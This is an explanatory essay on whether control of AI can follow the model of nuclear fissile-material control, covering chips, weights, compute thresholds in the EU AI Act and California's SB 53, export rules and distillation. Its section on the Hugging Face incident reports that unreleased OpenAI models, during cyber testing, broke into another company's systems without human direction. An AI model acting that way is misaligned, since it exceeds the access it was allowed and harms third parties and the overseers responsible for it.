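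Uranium enrichment is a continuous process, and the line between peaceful and military uranium is a legal one. The line is still very useful, because a state that crosses it has to do something inspectors can look for, such as rearranging its centrifuges or moving its fuel.

### The 1946 attempt to separate safe from dangerous

Acheson's committee relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The board wanted to avoid an international monopoly on all atomic energy, which it thought would be hard to live under, so it tried to work out which activities governments and companies could safely keep.

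*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls an activity "safe" only if, under light supervision, it can't contribute to a bomb even if the people running it want it to. Using radioactive tracers in medicine easily qualifies, as do small research reactors. An activity is "dangerous" if it helps to solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and building the weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives are therefore all dangerous.

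*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that an international authority run the dangerous activities itself. It argues that inspection alone wouldn't be enough, because rival nations would still be competing in the activities that inspectors were trying to police.

Power stations did not fit neatly into this scheme. The committee judged that a power reactor could be safe if it ran on "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material mixed with another isotope (form) of the same element that makes it much less suitable for bombs. But a dangerous plant had to make that fuel first, and it would generate electricity as a by-product. The committee expected about half of all atomic power to come from dangerous plants.

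Denaturing also turned out to be a weaker safeguard than many readers had assumed. Less than two weeks after publication, the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They estimated that a country would probably need one to three years to build plants to remove the added isotope and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plants, it might need only some months. The scientists still thought denaturing would help, but said it could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war. The committee had anticipated some of this, writing that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" and that no control agency would deserve confidence unless it was qualified to keep re-examining that line.

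A version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations and failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 instead lets a state without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and extract plutonium for peaceful purposes if it accepts IAEA safeguards. The 1946 committee had called the chances of security "hopeless" if nations carried on such activities themselves. That has been too pessimistic so far, but the committee identified a real weakness. According to Asterisk, a state can obey all the rules and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

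### Most states chose not to build a bomb

Control over fissile material only partly explains why there are so few nuclear powers. Carl Robichaud argues in his Asterisk article that there are only nine because most states weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it.

Failed forecasts of nuclear proliferation support this. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentives to follow. Since then, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its six weapons. Around two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge. If ability were the main barrier, many of these countries would have nuclear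 weapons today.

Robichaud attributes the restraint to several things. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without nuclear weapons. Supplier states agreed on which exports required safeguards. States that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes, and a norm against acquiring the bomb gradually took hold.

Controls on fissile material affect whether a state chooses to give up the bomb, so the effects of control and choice are hard to separate. A weapons programme that takes ten expensive years and may provoke an attack is easier to give up than one that takes six months. But some of the success clearly came from politics, so finding an ingredient of AI as easy to control as plutonium wouldn't guarantee the same result. The political success may also be harder to repeat with AI. Sweden and Australia could give up the bomb and keep nearly everything else they wanted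 from modern technology, but a country that gave up advanced AI would lose its uses in medicine, business and government as well as its military uses.

### Four candidates for AI's fissile material

The obvious candidates for an AI equivalent are the chips, data and algorithms that developers need to train a model, and the weights that result. Algorithms here are the methods and code that turn data into a trained model. The table applies the four tests from the first section to each candidate, with fissile material for comparison.

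| Candidate | Prevents the harm? | Spares ordinary use? | Can others check it? | Keeps working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes. No nuclear bomb works without it. | Mostly. Power reactors can run on low-enriched fuel. | Mostly. Inspectors can weigh it if they have access. | Yes. Nobody has found a substitute since 1945. |
| Chips | Partly. Without enough of them nobody can train a large model, but running a copied one takes far fewer. | Partly. Ordinary commercial AI needs the same chips, though a rule can exempt small users. | Mostly. Inspectors can count chips, but can't easily see what they are computing. | Less each year. Better methods get more out of each chip. |
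| Data | Rarely. Most training data is harmless on its own. | No. The same text teaches a model useful things. | No. Copies cost nothing and leave no trace. | No. Developers can collect or generate more. |
| Algorithms | Partly. Withholding a better method would slow dangerous projects. | No. The same methods train harmless models. | No. An inspector can't tell who knows a method. | No. Methods leak, and other researchers rediscover them. |
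| Weights | Mostly. An attacker needs a model to run. | Partly. People can still use a closed model through its developer, but they can't study or adapt it freely. | Only while the developer keeps them secret. Nobody can count the copies after a leak. | No. One release is permanent, and others can train similar models. |

Governments have trouble restricting access to algorithms. The US government tried with RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Data is also hard to restrict, since anyone with a copy can make another.

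Model weights are the closest match to fissile material in that someone who has them can skip the expensive part of building a model, much as someone who steals weapons-grade uranium can skip enrichment. But weights can be copied, so one stolen set can supply everyone who has an internet connection and enough chips to run the model, whereas a stolen kilogram of uranium supplies at most part of one bomb.

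That leaves chips, which do best on the third test and reasonably well on the others.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for controlling AI through chips. It gives four reasons why chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models.

Large collections of chips are detectable because the data centres that hold them need so much power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Chips are also excludable, since their holder can stop others from using them, and two users can't have the same computing power at once. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up how fast each one works.

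Finally, very few companies can make advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of them, Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centres, and one Dutch company, ASML, built the machines that print the finest circuits. The supply of nuclear equipment is less concentrated, with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list.

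These four properties show that governments could control chips, but not that doing so would prevent harm. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that small, specialised models could be dangerous without using much computing power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

They also qualify the comparison with uranium. A chip is less like a lump of uranium than a centrifuge, because it does the processing. A data centre is then like an enrichment plant, and the trained model is like the enriched uranium. Nuclear inspectors track the uranium that leaves the plant as well as the centrifuges, but the product of a data centre is a file. Sastry and colleagues say that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights, which would let a person with moderate expertise bypass the computing needed for training. By contrast, a country that learns how a bomb works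 still needs the material to build one.

Chips also emit no radiation, so border guards can't detect them the way they might detect plutonium. As developers learn to do more with less computing, a capability that only a few companies can afford to develop will spread to others. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that chip controls may delay a capability's spread without preventing it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang take the analogy much further. They want states to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep the chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

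Their plan copies much of nuclear practice. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and the buyer would have to report any resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips with the records, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. Owners would have to prove that they had scrapped old chips. Engineers could also build controls into chips, which they can't do with uranium. A chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down if it was in the wrong country.

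Hendrycks and colleagues argue that computing power largely determines what a model can do, as the quantity of fissile material influences the size of an explosion. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that chips matter, but it doesn't show that a given ability will always need the same number of chips. The physics of fission does set a fixed requirement for the fissile material in a bomb.

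The plan is also poorly matched to its main target, terrorist groups. A terrorist group is very unlikely to train a leading model. It would more likely download an open model or steal a closed one, and tracking tens of thousands of chips does little to stop either. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that tracking chips isn't enough, and propose separate measures to protect weights from theft and to stop people misusing models through their developers. For rival great powers, they rely on deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage any project by the other that looks like a bid for dominance. Their strategy is therefore a reasonable argument for tracking chips as one layer of defence, but it implies that no single layer can limit AI the way control of fissile material limits nuclear weapons.

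### The case against the analogy

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) attacks the comparison on three grounds.

The essay first argues that AI has a much broader range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear technology has civilian uses, but its most important political application is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI has applications in nearly every industry, and even most of its military uses are likely to be in areas such as decision support. The essay adds that AI is only one of many things that could help a country build weapons of mass destruction. More physics PhDs would also help, but governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons.

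Like the National Institute for Public Policy's objection to AI arms control, this objection is weaker against a plan to restrict an input. Nuclear control restricts fissile material without banning nuclear physics, radiotherapy or electricity. Defenders of chip controls could answer that a rule about very large clusters would similarly leave most users of AI alone. But they would have to concede that the companies with those clusters also build widely used products, so the rule would disrupt ordinary life more than controls on plutonium do.

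The second premise is that AI has no excludable input. The essay describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which only works if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Chips come closest to such an input, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale. The few companies that make them have only a temporary lead, and export controls give other countries a reason to develop substitutes. If open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states won't need huge stocks of the best chips.

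The smuggling argument is weaker than it seems, because smugglers have also evaded nuclear controls, most famously the network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, and few people conclude that fissile material is uncontrollable. The essay also exaggerates how scarce the raw material for a bomb is. The IAEA counts ten tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity, and a standard shipping cylinder holds more than eight tonnes. Most countries lack the industry to enrich it, which makes uranium more like chips than the essay acknowledges.

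The point about substitutes is much stronger. Eighty years of research haven't produced a nuclear bomb without fissile material, whereas AI researchers regularly find ways to get the same performance from fewer or weaker chips. The two sides disagree less about this than their rhetoric implies. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls gain some time, and Sastry and colleagues don't expect chip controls to hold back a capability permanently. They mostly disagree about whether the delay would be long enough to justify the controls.

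The essay's third premise is that AI's strategic value rises continuously with its quality, like that of engines or aircraft carriers, whereas even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. Non-proliferation can therefore be judged by whether a state has a nuclear weapon, but AI control has no such clear test. If a rival has a model that is 80% as good, it isn't clear whether containment has succeeded or failed.

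The premise holds well for competition between states. It is less convincing for misuse, because an attack may require a certain level of skill, and a model just short of that level may not help at all. The essay also acknowledges that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a sudden, lasting advantage, but treats the idea as unproven.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that bombs and advanced models both depend on finite physical inputs, and that few actors control enough chips to build the best models. But they think the important similarities end there.

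In their view, nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while no "mode" separates a helpful AI system from a harmful one. They overstate the nuclear side when they say that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose, because some power stations run on recycled plutonium. The path to weapons-grade uranium is also gradual, as the enrichment figures show. Still, the difference in degree between nuclear technology and AI is large. An inspector can measure the physical difference between bomb-grade uranium and reactor fuel, but nothing comparable distinguishes a model's weights in a chemist's hands from the same weights in a terrorist's. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI has low distinguishability.

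Klyman and Piliero also point out that an open model can be copied across a border without attracting the attention that moving reactors, fuel and scientists does. They add that governments had a monopoly on early nuclear technology, whereas companies built 51 of the notable AI models of 2023 and governments built two. A treaty between states would therefore have to bind a private industry that none of them fully controls.

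Like Vaynman and Volpe, they would rather restrict behaviour than technology. The agreements they take as models include the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Such rules don't go out of date when a new chip appears, but they depend on catching violators and offer little protection against anyone who hasn't agreed to them.

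### Uses of the analogy that don't need a close match

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many compare AI with nuclear weapons in ways that don't require the technologies to be alike. But the critics assume that the point of the comparison is to copy nuclear policy.

Some works borrow concepts from nuclear history. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to threats of sabotage. Others look for mistakes to avoid. One work in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance, and warns that a plan to lock in one country's lead in AI would look just as unfair to its rivals. A third group uses history to widen the range of policies people will consider. If serious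 officials once proposed handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, a similar proposal for AI can't be dismissed as too strange to discuss.

Hatz also counts it as a benefit when the comparison shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is fair, but it makes the analogy very hard to fault, because matches and mismatches both count in its favour. Hatz gives good reasons to keep studying nuclear history, but they don't answer the narrower objection that AI lacks an input as indispensable and as hard to copy as fissile material.

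Several of the works Hatz reviewed accept that objection and conclude that governments should concentrate on hardware as the best available substitute, because software is too difficult to inspect. One of them, Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for past nuclear agreements if states focus on chips and develop the methods and institutions early. The nuclear system had decades to develop, and it became much stricter only after India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

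## Defining the target by computing power

A government that wants to limit AI through hardware can restrict who owns advanced chips, how much computing goes into training a model, or how much goes into running one. A rule aimed at one of these targets can leave the other two untouched, though policy debates often lump all three together as "compute".

### Chips, training runs and running a model

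Rules about chips limit capacity, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), while rules about training limit the total number of operations (FLOP), however long they take. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used both measures, requiring companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster of that size, working at 40% of its theoretical speed, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cluster half as big would take about 58 days.

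Chip rules affect many people who will never train a leading model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total, and others owned or used the rest.

Running a model is the least regulated of the three. A model performs about two operations per weight for each word-piece (token) it reads or writes, so a short answer takes little computing. But developers can also have a model "reason" at length before it answers, and this extra computing can make it much more capable without further training.

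### Estimating the size of a training run

The rule of thumb for pretraining compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much work, which adds four more operations.

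Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, so anyone can do the sum:

1. N is 405 billion weights, or 4.05 × 10¹¹.
2. D is 15.6 trillion tokens, or 1.56 × 10¹³.
3. C is 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This puts Llama 3.1 at nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the Californian threshold of 10²⁶, the two figures that appear most often in law.

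In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the weights process each token, so N in the formula should count only those weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With N at 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both lines. Using all 671 billion by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model above the European line.

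Outsiders rarely know N and D for a closed model, so they estimate compute from hardware instead. *My picture of the present in AI* does this for Anthropic's Mythos. It starts with about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which can together perform 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic. Running them for three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the final estimate for Mythos is roughly 10²⁷. Every number in this calculation is a guess about information the company keeps private, and small errors compound when the numbers are multiplied together.

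### The thresholds in law

| Rule | What it measures | Line | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Total training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Total training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | Enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate) | Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | Introduced in September 2025 |
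| Executive Order 14110 | Training compute and cluster capacity | 10²⁶ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Framework (US) | Chip exports, and the training compute of closed models | Quotas by country, and 10²⁶ FLOP | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Training compute of large developers' models | 10²⁵ FLOP | Proposed since June 2026 |

Developers may build models above these thresholds. In Europe, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk, so its developer has extra duties to test it and reduce its risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable.

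California's threshold is more rigid. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers of such models must publish a transparency report, and the largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law leaves the content of these safety measures to the developer.

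AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law, after California and New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often set a high training threshold, and that California and New York put duties only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, targeted chips as well as training runs, because it would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power.

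California's legislators knew that the computing threshold would become outdated. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's findings, in which the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. The Department of Technology must therefore review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature.

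The law also requires the department to consider in its review whether a definition is simple, whether it lets a developer work out before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These criteria favour training compute over almost any alternative, because a developer has to plan a large run in advance and can easily calculate 6ND.

### The export rules on chips

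The United States began restricting the export of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation. The first rule covered chips that exceeded set thresholds for both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same processing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, one of these versions. A year after the first rule, the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which extended the restrictions to the versions Nvidia had made for China.

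The Biden administration went much further in its last days, in January 2025, with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes three tiers: trusted allies could get chips easily, countries of concern were strictly denied them, and everyone else had a quota of computing power. The framework also controlled the export of weights for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Open models were exempt because licensing the export of weights that anyone can download would achieve little.

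The framework lasted four months before the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, calling it burdensome for industry and damaging to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a share of the revenue.

### What a training threshold misses

#### Better algorithms

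According to a widely used 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. At that rate, the requirement falls ninefold in two years. A developer could then match the performance of a model that originally needed 10²⁶ FLOP with only about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP.

The loss could be much greater. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the improvement at sixtyfold a year, which would be 3,600-fold over two years. The same model would then need about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the computation Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

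A critic of that estimate objects that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so almost any later model that matches them looks like a breakthrough. The critic expects that the method would agree with earlier, lower estimates if these two models were excluded. This seems a fair criticism of the sixtyfold figure as a measure of scientific progress. But as the critic accepts, matching an inefficient model really does take much less compute the second time. A regulator worried about copycats has to consider how much compute they would need, whether or not the first developer used its own efficiently.

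Even on the threefold estimate, 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 should produce a model roughly as capable as 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have produced in October 2023, when Biden signed his order. California's law uses the same threshold as the order, but the models it exempts are much stronger.

#### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its computing total, so a developer can't escape the law by moving work from pretraining to a later stage. But the law counts every operation equally, even though one used for reinforcement learning may add more ability, or different ability, than one used for pretraining.

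Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two. The speedup began in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models rose and developers focused more on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the speedup, but it does suggest that a relationship between compute and ability fitted to 2023 models would poorly predict the ability of 2026 models.

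Training thresholds don't count longer reasoning, because it happens when somebody runs the finished model. Writing 1,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, so the model could produce about 47 billion answers of that length before using as much computing as Meta used to train it. A user who uses a hundred times more computing on one hard problem still uses a negligible amount compared with any training threshold. Daley makes this point about reasoning models, which can gain new capabilities without a new training run that a monitor could detect.

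#### Copying a large model's skill into a smaller one

In distillation, a developer has a large "teacher" model write out answers and then trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student can learn a skill this way with far less computing power than it would need to learn it from scratch. Suppose a student has 30 billion weights and trains on a trillion tokens of the teacher's writing. By the 6ND formula, this training takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/500 of California's threshold.

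In January 2025, DeepSeek published results showing that this can require little material. It improved several much smaller open models using about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions, from its reasoning model R1.

A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's. The EU AI Act does this in part, since its recitals count the computing used to generate artificial training data, but not the computing used to train the teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead extended coverage to models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. But many students cost far less than that, and a regulator may have trouble proving which model's answers a student was trained on.

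#### Small military systems

According to Gupta and Reddie, the Ukrainian military is using models with only millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on cheap processors around 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun contains pictures for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Both projects need far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

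These examples show that training thresholds are no use for controlling military AI in general. The examples are weaker evidence against the thresholds in SB 53 or the AI Act, because lawmakers were worried about general models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, not about better ship detectors.

### What it catches needlessly

Training compute also rises when a developer is wasteful. Llama 3.1 405B still counts as a systemic-risk model in Europe unless Meta gets it exempted, even though developers have since released better models trained with less compute. A threshold therefore covers the developers that used the most compute, including any that stand out only because they used it inefficiently.

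A model's size is also a poor guide to its use. California's expert group advised the state on thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), before the legislature passed SB 53. *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, summarises the report as finding static thresholds both too narrow and too broad. It contrasts a small model that helps to design malware, which ought to get scrutiny, with a larger one that a business uses only for analytics, which might not need any.

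The number of models covered needlessly is also likely to grow. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep", since cheaper computing and continued investment will push more models over the threshold. A fixed threshold can become too strict and too lax at the same time, because cheaper computing brings companies with ordinary products over it while efficient developers build more dangerous models below it.

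### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders had overestimated how much computing the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some took considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, backslashN (2026) writes that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

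According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic had already described Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, as below 10²⁶ FLOP, with a training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic said then that future models would be much bigger, but nearly two years later most of its new models were still below that threshold.

McCandlish didn't say which models were above the threshold. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, while several other Opus models used less. If he is right, California's law still covers Anthropic as a company and applies to its strongest models, but it misses the very capable models just below them.

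ifeng's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He said progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. He concluded that regulators should also look at what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar remark from a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The staff member favours pretraining loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text, over compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to be a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

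#### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish gave a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, as an example of what the threshold can miss. Hugging Face reported the breach in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while it was testing their cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* that no person had directed the attack.

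McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents involving "frontier models", and a model qualifies only if its training exceeded that threshold. If a model below the threshold breaks into another company's systems, SB 53 doesn't require its developer to tell the state, however serious the break-in.

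#### A tenfold lower line

Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress. The threshold would then correspond to roughly the same level of capability as it did in late 2024, but that level would rise again as algorithms continued to improve.

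McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures, though he admits he can't see other companies' data. The proposal does at least run against Anthropic's narrow interest in having fewer of its models regulated, and he accepted that publishing the figures would help competitors.

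In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning predicted that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (both are 90% ranges). Lowering the line from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would therefore only about double the number of models it covers. Anthropic's version would cover fewer, because it exempts small developers. A few hundred models is a lot for a regulator to examine closely, but manageable if most of them only need a short report.

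The forecast now warrants some caution because it depends on outside estimates of how much computing power developers use. If those estimates were too high for Claude, they may also be too high for other models, and the true counts could be lower at both thresholds.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed budget. But the threshold rises whenever someone trains a bigger model. If one company trains a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold rises to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a competitor that efficiently trains a dangerous model with 10²⁶ FLOP becomes even less likely to get any attention.

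### Gupta and Reddie's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made an early case against compute thresholds in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, because small new models were outperforming much larger old ones and developers could improve a model's answers after training. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months later, and the problem she described has since become much more serious.

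Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, published a broader criticism in January 2026. They use "LLM mirage" for the belief that a system's danger depends mostly on how much computing went into it, so that restricting computing is enough to prevent misuse. They trace the belief to research on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably as developers add data, weights and compute. This made compute look like a single measure of progress. In Gupta and Reddie's account, officials liked this measure because they already knew how to license and inspect physical goods, and compute, a practical bottleneck for research, gradually became a stand-in for the risk of weapons.

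Gupta and Reddie's most interesting argument is that the US government never specified what it was trying to prevent, so nothing held the policy in place when priorities changed. Officials could defend the Diffusion Framework only as a rule about infrastructure, and its opponents could attack it as bad for American industry. When the government dropped it, nobody had to show that the dangers it addressed had gone away. Gupta and Reddie see the H200 sales the same way, as a negotiation over commercial interests in which "security" meant whatever threshold was convenient.

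A vague purpose makes a rule easier to abandon, but a precise one might not have saved this rule. A new administration that wanted to sell more chips could have rescinded a well-defined rule too, and governments regularly abandon policies whose aims are well understood. Executive Order 14110 named the harms it was meant to address, and President Trump still revoked it on his first day back in office.

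Second, Gupta and Reddie argue that defining the boundary by compute gives false reassurance. Besides the small military systems, they cite DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with American export rules. DeepSeek's H800 chips complied only because the first rule tested connection speed, and they had almost the processing power of the chips that the rule banned. This shows a chipmaker designing its product around a threshold, as Gupta and Reddie would expect, but it is weaker evidence of what China could do under a better-drafted rule.

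They also object that these rules favor large companies and rich countries. Smaller laboratories often can't afford the reporting and secure facilities that large companies can, and chip quotas push poorer countries into renting AI from richer ones. People in those poorer countries also face surveillance from imported systems that no compute threshold covers. This is a serious complaint about the Diffusion Framework, which rationed chips by country. It has much less force against a law like SB 53, since a laboratory too small to afford the reporting is very unlikely to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

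Gupta and Reddie would define weaponization by intent and capability. They would still set thresholds on compute, as well as on data and algorithms, and would use regularly updated tests of models to decide where those thresholds should be.

### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't alone determine what developers have to do about them. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that compute should trigger further scrutiny and that later stages should use other evidence, such as capability tests.

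Defining the target by compute has practical advantages. Developers know approximately how much compute they will use before they start training, so the duty to prepare can begin before a dangerous model exists, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. The figure is also easy to calculate, and a compute threshold exempts nearly all AI developers without further inquiry.

The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint about needless catches. If an inefficient or harmless model crosses the line, the developer does some tests, and the second stage clears it. But the argument is a poor answer to the complaint about misses, because a model that stays below the line never reaches the second stage. McCandlish's disclosure matters so much because the filter was supposed to catch leading general-purpose models, unlike small drones, and it missed some of them.

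Defenders of a compute threshold can respond by lowering it, as Anthropic proposes, or by adding a way to cover models below it. The EU AI Act does both, setting its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and letting the Commission designate models below it, while California does neither. However, the power to designate is only useful if the regulator learns of a capable model below the threshold, which requires a source of information other than compute.

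The disclosure also complicates the claim that outsiders can verify training compute. Until December 2026, close observers of the industry were guessing at Claude's figures, and according to McCandlish their guesses were generally too high. An inspector with access to a developer's records could do much better, but none of the American laws provides for routine inspections, so regulators currently have to rely mostly on what developers tell them.

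### Compute as a warning sign

Daley defends a more modest way for rival states to use compute thresholds. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set size on specified chips, and let the other monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. That could be useful if both expect the race to continue and neither expects a small lead to last.

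Training compute suits this purpose because a very large run leaves evidence before anyone has a finished model to deploy. As Daley points out, a monitor that detects a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps.

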